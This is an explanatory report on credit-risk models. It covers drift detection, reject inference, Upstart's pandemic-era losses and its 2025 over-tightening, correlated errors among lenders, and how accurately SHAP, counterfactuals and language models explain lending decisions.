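Drift can be a change in the mix of applicants or in how risky applicants with the same credit history are, and the two need different remedies. A lender that starts advertising to students will get younger applicants with shorter credit histories, but a student may still be just as risky as earlier applicants with the same history. In a recession, applicants may look the same on paper while more of them lose their jobs and default.

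To check whether its applicants have changed, a bank can calculate the population stability index (PSI). It divides applicants into score bands and compares each band's current share with its share when developers built the model:

PSI = sum of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

In this invented example, the share of high-risk applicants has grown from 20% to 35%:

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
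|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.0535 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.0839 |
| Total | | | 0.1374 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher means a major change. These limits have no firm statistical basis.

A model with a high PSI can still be accurate. Suppose the three bands have PDs of 2%, 5% and 12%, and the new mix raises the average PD from 4.9% to 6.4%. The model's predictions rise with it, and if the model is still right about each band, the bank doesn't need a new one. Now suppose the mix had stayed the same, but borrowers in every band had become 50% more likely to default. The true default rate would be 7.35%, but the model would still predict 4.9% and the PSI would be zero.

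The index helps a bank spot unfamiliar applicants or a broken data feed. To detect changed behaviour, the bank has to compare predictions with outcomes, and totals alone can be misleading. Suppose a model gives 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 renters a PD of 10% each. Later, 15% of the homeowners default but only 5% of the renters. The total is still 200 defaults, as predicted, but the model is now wrong about both groups.

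*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) proposes a method that can detect this kind of change. For a logistic regression, it calculates the following for each loan, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0:

(outcome − predicted PD) × each of the borrower's characteristics

While the model fits, these products average about zero. In the example they add up to +50 for homeowners and −50 for renters, so the bank can see that something has changed and where. In the study's simulation, this method detected drift that error-tracking methods could not, because the drift left the expected error rate unchanged. The method also works for neural networks. The researchers applied it to a logistic regression and a small network, both trained on loans from 2003 to 2005, and monitored them from January 2007 into the subprime crisis.

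Lenders can also mistake a change in their own records for drift. If a lender starts counting loans as defaults when they are 60 days late instead of 90, its default rate rises even though borrowers are behaving as before. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore keeps the rule for labelling loans fixed while it examines which type of shift the evidence supports.

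The protocol's review of earlier work describes adversarial validation, a remedy for a change in applicants that Qian and colleagues tried on Lending Club loans in 2022. The lender trains a second model to tell old applicants from new ones, and can then train its credit model on the old applicants who look most like the new. This can't correct for a change in behaviour, because the old applicants repaid or defaulted under earlier economic conditions.

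### Do complex models lose more accuracy?

The statistician David Hand argued in 2006 that complex models may lose their advantage over simple ones as conditions change, because some of the finer patterns they learn may belong only to the years in the training data. A published *Comment* on Hand's essay quotes the warning that drift may have "reduced any advantage that the more sophisticated tree model may have". It replies that good credit modellers anticipate such shifts and design models that are relatively insensitive to them. It also suggests a compromise of fitting a linear model first and then a decision tree to whatever the linear model leaves unexplained.

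Recent evidence from credit gives Hand's concern little support. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compared logistic regression, XGBoost and a model that represents each borrower's credit history as curves over time. All three had a somewhat lower AUC on later borrowers than on borrowers from the training period, but their order didn't change. Logistic regression scored 0.882, XGBoost about 0.885 and the new model 0.890. The new model's lead was statistically significant over logistic regression but not over XGBoost. XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression was so small that a lender might reasonably prefer the simpler method.

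The drop in performance can be small for scorecards too. In *A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014), a scorecard performed 0.93% worse on applicants from 2011 than on those from 2009 and 2010. Its developers had limited the drop in advance by adjusting characteristics that were unstable over time.

Frequent retraining may add little while conditions are stable. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tested this on inspection records, where experts look for anomalies, not on loans. It divided the records into five consecutive periods. A model retrained for each period and a model trained only once, at the start, both had an average F1 of 0.87. The model trained once did slightly worse in the last two periods, which suggests that retraining would eventually have been worthwhile.

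The LSTM network for fraud detection lost far more accuracy than XGBoost on later IEEE-CIS payments. This is the clearest example of a complex model losing more, but boosted trees are also complex, so complexity alone can't explain the difference.

None of this is strong evidence of how models perform in economic shocks, which are rare and differ from one another. The lending company Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022 show what can happen to a complex model during one such shock, the pandemic.

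### The outcomes a lender never sees

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records in a bank's database. Loan officers interview them, accept 600 and refuse 400. The officers base their decisions partly on warning signs that nobody records, so only 5% of the accepted applicants default, whereas 15% of the refused applicants would have. A model trained on the bank's loans estimates a 5% probability of default for all such applicants. If the bank then replaces the officers with the model and accepts all 1,000, 90 of them (9%) default. The bank could not have predicted this from its repayment records, which covered only accepted applicants.

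*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that the harm from missing outcomes depends on why they are missing. If a lender accepted people at random, its borrowers would represent all its applicants, but lenders don't do this. If a lender decides only on recorded characteristics, any accepted borrowers who share a refused applicant's characteristics can still be a fair guide to whether that applicant would have repaid. The harm is greatest when the decision also depends on something outside the data. For example, a lender may manually refuse people with a county court judgment, a British court order to repay a debt, even when the scorecard favours them. If the model's data leave out these judgments, the accepted borrowers will look safer than the whole group of applicants.

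Missing outcomes distort testing as well as training. A lender can test a new model only on people it accepted under the old one, so it has no outcomes for applicants it refused then but would accept now. Lenders often buy a new model to reach these applicants.

**Reject inference** is the attempt to fill this gap by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers have tried several methods:

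- *Augmentation* gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants. If a lender accepted one in five people in a band, each of them counts five times. In the example with the loan officers, this would still give a PD of 5%.
- *Heckman's model* estimates acceptance and default together, so it can allow for unrecorded reasons that affect both. Its answer depends on assumptions about how the two are related, which the lender can't check without the missing outcomes.
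- *Self-learning* trains a model on accepted borrowers, uses it to label some of the refused applicants, and trains again on the enlarged data. Any mistakes in the first model's labels become training data for the next.
- *Credit bureau records* can show how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that including refused applicants may not correct the bias unless the lender still has the characteristics it used to make the original decisions. It also notes that some institutions can't realistically buy the bureau data.

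It is hard to tell whether reject inference has worked, because the true outcomes for rejected applicants are still missing. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, proposed a version of self-learning that trains the labelling model and the final credit model differently. It did better than ordinary self-learning and earlier methods on a real dataset. Kozodoi also proposed judging the methods with expert knowledge instead of invented outcomes. This makes the comparison more credible, but it then depends on what the experts know about people who never received a loan. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias*, removing all the bias may not be desirable, because there is a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping the scorecard accurate.

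Upstart, a US company whose models approve and price loans for banks and investors, has tried using outside records on a large scale. Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) describes Model 25, whose developers matched past applicants with similar loans they later took elsewhere. On Upstart's own measure, the latest updates improved accuracy by about one percentage point on loans like those it had already made, and by more than 100 times as much on loans it had not won. This gap suggests the earlier model had little information about these people. But the method provides no data on applicants whom every lender refused, and a borrower might have repaid differently at another interest rate.

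The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of people whom the model would refuse. Suppose a lender makes 200 such loans of €10,000 each, a quarter of the borrowers default, and the lender loses 60% of the amount owed on each default. The sample costs €300,000 before interest income, and the lender learns the group's default rate to within about six percentage points. A large lender may find that worth paying for, but it also has to consider the harm to the 50 borrowers who default on loans it would normally have refused.

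### Upstart's losses and its later caution

During the pandemic, US government support helped many borrowers keep up their payments. A lender that based its default probabilities on those months could easily have mistaken temporary help for lasting reliability. In a letter to investors, *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (2022), Dave Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, wrote that the support led to a large decline in defaults on most types of loan in 2020 and that its end in late 2021 led to a large increase.

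By March 2022, an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because pools of loans made in 2021 seemed to be deteriorating faster than earlier ones (S&P Global, 2022). One pool from the start of 2022 did especially badly. Morningstar DBRS (2024), a credit rating agency, had expected the pool to lose 14.65% of its original balance. By February 2024, losses had reached 21.11%, and the agency more than doubled its forecast of lifetime losses, to 33.75%. Losses on three pools from 2021 were also above the agency's first forecasts.

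The 14.65% was the agency's forecast, not Upstart's, so the error wasn't the lending model's alone. The safer claims on these pools performed better than the loans themselves. KBRA (2026), another rating agency, confirmed that all the notes from the last 2021 pool had been repaid in full. Such notes have a cushion that absorbs the first losses, so repayment doesn't show that the model's probabilities were right. In a review of 13 Upstart deals the same year, KBRA upgraded seven classes of notes, affirmed 14 and downgraded one because it expected investors in that class to lose most of their principal.

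Girouard defended the model by saying that it still separated good borrowers from bad. According to the letter, it did so five times as precisely as FICO, the standard US credit score, across almost two million loans. Girouard added that nobody could realistically expect a risk model to predict major economic events. Institutional investors had bought quarterly batches of loans since the start of 2018, and the company expected 12 of these to beat their target return and five to miss it. The company did not expect any of the banks' batches from 2018 to 2021 to miss their target, though banks mostly kept safer loans.

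The distinction between ranking and calibration is sound, but the comparison with FICO probably overstates the model's advantage. Upstart had already approved every loan in it. Borrowers with low FICO scores appear in the data only if other information in their files led the model to approve them, so FICO would look less informative among these borrowers than among all applicants. This is another effect of missing outcomes. Good ranking also doesn't protect investors who bought loans at a price that assumed too few defaults.

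Upstart's *2023 Annual Report* treats ranking risk and adjusting to the economy as separate abilities. That year the company launched the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how economic conditions affect defaults. The index averaged about 0.8 in 2021 and was above 1.4 for most of 2025. By Upstart's calculation, a loan in 2021 was 43% less likely to default than a statistically identical one in 2025. A borrower with an 8% probability of default in 2021 would therefore have had a probability of about 14% in 2025.

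After the losses on its 2021 and 2022 loans, Upstart had the opposite problem in 2025. The index rose by almost 0.2 points during the third quarter before falling back, and the company's models responded by approving fewer people, charging more and offering smaller loans. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). At 23.9%, the quarter's applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans. Lending came to $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and the shares opened 14.8% lower the next day, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

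Paul Gu, then Upstart's chief technology officer, attributed part of the response to sampling error. A made-up example shows why a model that reacts quickly is also prone to false alarms. A lender expects 200 missed payments a month, and chance typically moves that number by 14, or 7%. Each month it updates its risk estimate by blending the latest figure with the previous estimate. The table shows what happens if true risk suddenly rises by 40%, and how far chance typically moves the estimate when true risk has not changed.

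| Weight on the latest month | Increase recognised after one month | After three months | Typical false movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 35% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 4% | 11% | 1.6% |

A lender that uses the lower weight charges too little for loans for months, while one that uses the higher weight sometimes turns away sound borrowers because of noise. More data reduces the noise, but Upstart tries to detect changes in particular groups, such as federal employees, and each group has far fewer loans than the whole portfolio. Gu said the company had found a way to cut this measurement error by about half.

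Upstart defended the episode as "a feature, not a bug". Girouard conceded that the model was "maybe overreacting" but thought this better than reacting too little, and said that the company doesn't overrule its model. The company's press release was less equivocal, describing the platform as "performing exactly as designed" (Upstart, 2025). The model can have overreacted and still have worked as designed, since a model designed to respond quickly will sometimes respond to noise. It is hard to know whether the caution was justified, because there are no Upstart repayment records for the people the model turned away.

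Upstart also points to its recent returns. In its February 2026 earnings call, it reported that its last 12 quarterly batches of loans had returned an average of 6.08 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, with the weakest batch 2.7 points ahead. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* uses only eight batches, which raises the average to 7.09 points and the minimum to 6.23. Both results are good for investors, but returns include the interest that borrowers pay, so high rates can make up for inaccurate probabilities. Recent loans also still have years to run.

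Shareholders have sued the lending platform Upstart over alleged problems with its AI models. A May 2022 complaint alleged that the model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. In April 2026, another investor alleged that Model 22, the version in use in 2025, had been too conservative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). Both complaints concern what Upstart told investors, so even a ruling might not settle how good the models were.

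Upstart's record is evidence that a lender can get better at ranking borrowers by risk for years and still misjudge the overall level of risk. It can't show whether a simple scorecard would have done better. A scorecard with probabilities set in early 2021 would have faced the same change in the economy.

### When many lenders use one model

Upstart's rivals did not tighten their lending when it did. An analyst on the 2025 call noted that LendingClub and SoFi had reported very strong lending that quarter, so some of the people Upstart turned away could probably borrow elsewhere. They might not have had that option if all three companies had used the same model.

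Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the share refused by all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject about 80 of every 10,000 sound applicants, or 0.8%. If they share one model and one cut-off, all three will reject the same 2,000, or 20%. Each lender's own error rate is 20% in both cases, so none of them would notice a difference in its own tests.

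Real lenders fall between these extremes, because different models may still use the same credit bureau data. Suppose a fault in that data causes all three lenders to refuse the same 10% of sound applicants, and each lender independently refuses enough of the rest to bring its total to 20%. About 10.1% of sound applicants would then be refused by all three. Changing the algorithm would not lower that figure much, because the error is in the shared data.

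Pretrained models can also lead banks to make the same errors. If many banks adopted the same tabular foundation model without recalibrating it, its tendency to predict too few defaults could leave them all short of provisions at the same time.

The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and beyond, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers in an October report. It considered how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could switch. It also listed correlated market behaviour and weak model governance among the possible threats to stability. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, partly because they had little data on who depends on which supplier.

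In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set out its own analysis in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). An advisory group that the bank convenes later considered shared models more directly. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), its members warned that firms using the same or similar models could make correlated errors even if they bought the models from different vendors. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related concern that shared technology could create common points of failure across firms. These are the members' views and not the bank's policy.

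In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). UK authorities already had powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but the government had not yet designated any suppliers. A Treasury minister said the government expected to make its first designation decisions that year (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

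These warnings rest mostly on reasoning about how shared systems fail. They don't include a measurement of how often different lenders wrongly refuse the same people, and the three-lender calculation shows only how large the effect could be. Estimating the actual rate would require matching applications across lenders, which a credit bureau or supervisor could do more easily than a single bank.

### What monitoring, recalibration and fallback models can repair

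Monitoring works best when there are many outcomes to check. If a model predicts a 4% default rate and the true rate rises to 5%, a portfolio of 1,000 loans will have about 50 defaults instead of 40. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. With 10,000 loans, there will be about 500 defaults instead of 400, and a gap that large almost certainly reflects a real change. Lenders can get earlier warning by counting borrowers who are 30 days late on a payment, though some of them will catch up.

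When the overall level of risk has changed, recalibration can quickly correct a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts an average probability of default (PD) of 4%, but 6% of borrowers default. Adding about 0.43 to every borrower's log-odds roughly closes the gap. A PD of 2% becomes 3%, and one of 20% becomes 28%. In the 2014 scorecard study, the simplest adjustment, based on the average default rate, worked best when the researchers had only a short series of past defaults.

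But if only renters have become riskier, applying the same correction to everyone overcharges homeowners and undercharges renters. The lender then has to retrain the model, which requires enough new loan outcomes. Even prompt retraining can fail after an abrupt change, as it did on the Bitcoin data when a dark market closed. In fraud detection, criminals may also have changed their methods again by the time the new model is ready.

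A fallback model, such as an older scorecard that the bank maintains, is most useful when the main model stops working or receives faulty data. It offers less protection from a recession, because it was also trained on past loans. If both models were trained on the same accepted borrowers, the fallback also lacks data on refused applicants. A fallback from another vendor makes a bank less dependent on one supplier only if the two systems use different cloud services and data sources.

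A lender can also limit how far a model may tighten or loosen credit in a month without a person's approval. Such a limit might have reduced Upstart's unnecessary refusals in 2025. But it would also have slowed the response to a real deterioration like the one in late 2021, so the lender has to decide in advance whether unnecessary refusals or a slow response would do it more harm.

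## Can a complex model's decision be explained accurately?

Some tools reliably identify inputs that drive a complex model's refusals, but in the main independent comparison others did no better than choosing inputs at random. Even a good tool's explanation depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with and on how the tool treats correlated inputs, so there is no single right answer. Models simple enough to read directly avoid part of this problem, and on one well-known loan dataset they were no less accurate than complex ones.

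### One refusal or the whole model

A refused applicant wants to know what counted against them. A few reasons are enough if they are true of that application, and US lenders must legally state them. A validator, who tests a model independently of its developers, needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, including unusual ones.

An explanation that serves one of these purposes can fail at the other. Suppose one input adds 20 percentage points to the probability of default (PD) of 1% of applicants and doesn't affect the rest, while another input moves every applicant's PD by one point. Averaged over all applicants, the rare input's effect is 0.2 points and the common one's is 1 point, so the rare input ranks lower for the model as a whole. But it is the main reason for refusing the applicants it affects, so a lender that took its reasons from the overall ranking would give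 them a false reason.

As well as using explanations, validators can run the model on hypothetical applicants and see what it does. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that this works for complex models too, and that regulators could see the results before a lender uses the model.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is the most common tool for explaining single predictions. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. In credit, SHAP assigns each of the model's inputs a share of the difference between one applicant's probability of default (PD) and the average.

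Carlos, another invented applicant, has a low income and uses most of his card limit. The lender's model has only these two inputs and gives the following PDs:

| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 5% | 10% |
| Low income | 10% | 30% |

SHAP compares Carlos with a reference population. Here, half the people in it have a low income and a fifth have high card use, and the two are unrelated. Their average PD is 10%. To find the effect of Carlos's income alone, SHAP gives everyone his income and leaves their card use as it is:

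0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The same calculation for card use alone gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. With both inputs at Carlos's values, the PD is 30%.

Income therefore adds 4 points if it comes first (from 10% to 14%) and 10 points if it comes after card use (from 20% to 30%). The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- Income: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points
- Card use: (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points

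Together they make up the 20 points between Carlos's PD and the average. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *j* is

sum over every group S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The notation n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

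The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than half a million groups to check for each input. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes two shortcuts. Kernel SHAP works with any model and estimates the contributions from a sample of groups. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the contributions much faster, which makes boosted trees easier to explain this way than neural networks.

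### The same applicant with different reasons

Suppose the lender compares Carlos with another population, in which a fifth have a low income and half have high card use. The model, the average PD of 10% and Carlos's PD of 30% all stay the same. But income now gets 13 points and card use 7, so the main reason for refusing him has changed.

The model treats the two inputs equally, as the table of PDs shows, but SHAP gives more points to the one on which Carlos differs more from the reference population. If the lender compares him only with people who have a normal income and low card use, each input gets 12.5 points.

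None of these answers is wrong. Comparing Carlos with all applicants shows why he is riskier than the typical applicant, while a comparison with people who only just qualified shows why he didn't. A lender has to choose the comparison in advance and keep to it, or it could pick whichever reasons it preferred.

The rarity of defaults can affect the choice of reference population without anyone noticing. Developers sometimes train a model on a sample with equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters, and may then use that sample as the reference population. It contains more people with low incomes and high card use than the original population, so Carlos stands out less and his contributions fall from 7 and 13 points to 5.9 and 11.9.

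Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. For example, a simpler model might depend only on card use, with an average PD of 10% and a PD of 20% for people with high card use. The lender also records each person's card balance, which the model doesn't use but is high whenever card use is high. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs from the whole reference population and attributes the full 10-point increase to card use. Another fills them in only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs, and attributes 5 points to card use and 5 to the balance, although the balance has no effect on the model's output.

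The first version avoids that mistake but requires the model to predict the PD of people who can't exist, such as someone who uses most of a card limit and owes nothing. The training data included no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless.

When a model uses several related columns, the main reason can also rank lower in the explanation. If Carlos's 13 points for card use were split evenly across three columns, for the past month, quarter and year, each would get 4.3 points and income would come first with 7. Schwartz and colleagues warn that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one. They recommend checking correlations alongside the SHAP ranking.

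The contributions always add up to the full figure, but an auditor can't use that to choose between divisions, because different divisions can have the same total, just as 7 plus 13 and 13 plus 7 both make 20. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, applies SHAP to a measure of the capital a bank needs for trading losses, and argues that a division with nothing left over suits auditors because it accounts for the whole figure, though other divisions would account for it too.

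### Neither a cause nor advice

If Carlos paid down his cards, the model would lower his PD by 20 points, from 30% to 10%. He might expect a drop of only 13 points, because that is the contribution SHAP gives to card use. A normal income would also lower his PD by 20 points. Much of his risk comes from the combination of his card use and income, and SHAP splits that risk between the two inputs, so neither contribution shows what would happen if he changed only one of them.

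SHAP also describes how the model behaves, not why people default. If Carlos paid off his cards by borrowing from a relative, and no credit bureau recorded the loan, the model would give him a lower probability of default even though he owed just as much.

A **counterfactual explanation** comes closer to advice. It describes the smallest change to the application that would have led to a different decision. If *x* is the real application and *x′* a changed one, software looks for the *x′* that

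minimises distance(x, x′), subject to PD(x′) ≤ cut-off

With a cut-off of 15%, the lender could tell Carlos either that it would have accepted him with low card use or that it would have accepted him with a normal income. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures the size of a change, and there is no natural way to compare a drop in card use with a rise in income. The lender also has to rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. With a cut-off of 8%, neither change would be enough on its own, so the explanation would have to include both.

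A lender can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. This confirms what the model would have done that day, but the lender may have retrained the model or lowered its cut-off by the time Carlos reapplies. A counterfactual can also leave out the main reason for a high PD. If an applicant is barely over the cut-off, a small change to a minor input may reverse the decision.

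### Testing the tools without knowing the answer

Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a real model's decisions, so researchers need another way to check whether an explanation tool is accurate. The non-profit research group FinRegLab and two Stanford professors tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies on the same set of credit models (Blattner and Spiess, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). The models included a logistic regression, an XGBoost model, a small neural network and a larger network with hundreds of inputs, all trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

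For each refused applicant, a tool listed the inputs most responsible for the refusal. One test checked whether other applicants with similar values for those inputs were also likely to be refused. A second test changed the listed inputs in the applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell, then did the same with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the listed ones.

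Suppose improving the listed inputs lowers the average probability of default (PD) by nine points, compared with two points for random inputs and six for correlated ones. The tool has then found an effect that neither luck nor correlation fully explains. If improving random inputs also lowers the PD by nine points, the list is no better than a random one.

Some tools passed these tests, and others did no better than the correlated or even the random inputs. The accurate tools worked on both simple and complex models, and the poor ones were inaccurate on both. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that adopts a neural network.

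Accurate tools also tended to give similar explanations, but only after the researchers grouped related inputs. A logistic regression might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a complex model might have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools could list different inputs from that group and still both identify late mortgage payments as the problem. The group is probably a more useful reason for an applicant than any single input.

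The study is good evidence that a lender can find the inputs behind a refusal. The researchers couldn't test how well those inputs could be turned into readable reasons for the applicant's letter, because the company that supplied the data hid many of their names. They also couldn't confirm that the listed inputs were the most important ones, only that they mattered more than the alternatives tested. No tool was best at every task, and FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) advises lenders to choose one for the particular model and purpose.

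### Would a retrained model give the same reasons?

Banks retrain their models regularly, so a person refused credit for one reason in March may be given a different reason in April. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured how much SHAP rankings vary between models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance choices made during training. They trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

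The most important inputs kept nearly the same rank across models. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month ranked second in 93. The ranks of inputs in the middle varied much more. For example, whether the customer carried a balance in August 2005 ranged from 15th to 61st out of 79.

Lin and Wang also measured overall agreement among the 100 rankings and got 0.98, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. The score is high partly because some inputs hardly ever apply. The input that ranked last in every model recorded an eight-month payment delay in April 2005, which only two of the 30,000 customers had.

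These rankings are for the whole model, so the study doesn't show how stable the reasons for a single refusal are. Those reasons could be less stable, because the main reason for one person's refusal may be an input from the unstable middle of the overall ranking. Lin and Wang advise against citing an input in letters to customers if its rank changes a lot, even when it ranks near the top.

Defaults were also common in the data, at 22% of accounts. Where defaults are rare, a model has far fewer of them to learn from, and its explanations may change more from one version to the next. Adding artificial defaulters is a risky remedy, and Lin and Wang decided against it because it might have made the SHAP values inaccurate.

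SHAP may give different reasons for the same refusal and be correct each time, because two models with the same AUC can use different inputs to refuse the same person. In that case, the lender's decision has no single reason that would stay the same if the model were retrained. Explanations can also be designed to mislead, so a validator shouldn't rely only on those that the model's developers supply.

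### Language models as explainers

A language model can turn a list of SHAP values into a clear letter, but it can also write a convincing one without them. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested both uses on loans from Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model with 24 inputs, then gave 500 loans to each of GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

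When the researchers supplied the correct ranking of inputs and asked the language models to repeat it, the models made one error in 3,000 answers. One model wrote "Past 2 Months" for an input that covered late payments in the past two years. In a real letter, that would have been a false statement about the applicant. The test required only a list of input names, so it doesn't show how often errors would occur in full sentences.

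The language models did far worse when they had to work out the reasons themselves from the applicant's data and the predicted PD. The table shows how many of the four most important inputs they found, on average. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would find 17% of them on average.

| Language model | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples | Logistic regression, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
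| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% | 18% |

Without examples, the answers for XGBoost were close to chance. Newer language models might score higher, but if they were given only the applicant's data and the result, their answers about how the credit model works would still be guesses based on general knowledge about lending. To do better, they would need access to the credit model itself or to SHAP values.

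A lender could instead ask a language model to make the credit decision and explain it. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using three small open models with no training on past loans. The best, Gemma-2-9B, had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM. In Gemma's explanations, a high ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely, but according to SHAP, high ratios raised the model's estimates of the likelihood of repayment.

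This contradiction is a reason for caution, but its size is uncertain. AlMarri and colleagues asked for the effect of each input in general, separately from any loan decision. They also used a rough version of SHAP to save computing time, so some of the mismatch could come from SHAP. Even that version needed about 440 runs of the language model to explain one loan with 21 inputs.

### Models that need no separate explanation

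Some researchers argue that lenders should use a model that people can read instead of explaining one they can't. An additive model is a flexible kind of scorecard. It replaces the fixed points for each characteristic with a curve:

log-odds of default = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(card use) + …

Anyone can plot the curves and see exactly how income affects the result at every income level. One version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns each curve with many small trees, one input at a time.

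An additive model misses the effects of combinations of inputs. If its curves matched the other three groups in Carlos's table, it would give him a PD of 19% instead of 30%. Developers can fix this case by adding a term for a specific pair of inputs, which can still be plotted, but every added pair makes the model harder to read.

Schwartz and colleagues used Lending Club loans to measure how much predictive performance models lose when they are made easier to read. They trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the AUC with all 87 inputs and with the 20 most important.

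| Model | 87 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.674 | 0.672 |

The additive model was slightly more accurate than XGBoost and did not improve substantially with more than ten inputs. Adding up to nine pairs of inputs raised its F1 score by at most 0.4%. With ten inputs and no pairs, a validator can look at every curve in the model.

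This result is encouraging, but complex models had little advantage on this dataset. XGBoost beat logistic regression by only 0.003, whereas CatBoost's average lead in the 2026 benchmark by Baesens and colleagues was 0.035. Schwartz and colleagues also didn't tune their models extensively. An additive model could lose more accuracy where combinations of inputs matter more, as they do for Carlos.

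*Monotonic constraints* are a milder restriction. The developer requires that the predicted probability of default never fall when, for example, the number of missed payments rises and everything else stays the same. In a tree model, the training algorithm rejects any split that would break this rule. This prevents absurd reasons for refusal, such as having missed too few payments, but the model can still combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow.

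The loss of accuracy depends on whether the rule is true. More missed payments almost certainly mean more risk. The effect of the number of credit accounts is less clear, because someone with none has no track record and someone with 20 may have borrowed too much. A constraint on that input would force the model to be wrong about one end of the range.

Giving reasons for a decision can still be difficult with a readable model. If card use and card balance move together, training can divide their effect between their two curves almost arbitrarily. Even a scorecard needs a baseline for comparison before anyone can say which characteristic lost an applicant the most points. But everyone can see a readable model's full calculation, so its explanation doesn't have to be an approximation.

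### When a rule requiring simplicity does harm

Readable models are not always as accurate as complex ones, and Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that requiring them can leave both lenders and regulators worse off. In their theory, the regulator can't examine a complex model in full and may want something different from the lender, such as fewer losses in a recession. The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to read, or allow any model and set limits on a short summary of how it behaves.

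The summary is a regression of the model's scores on a few variables. The regulator decides how strongly the scores may depend on each variable overall, and the lender adjusts its model to match. In one example, the regulator's limit roughly halved the weight on the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. This lowered the predicted default rate by 1.1 points for someone whose share was ten percentage points higher than another borrower's. The rest of the model could stay as complex as before.

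The theory gives a condition for when this works better than requiring a simple model:

error in summarising (lender's model − regulator's ideal model) < error in summarising (regulator's ideal model)

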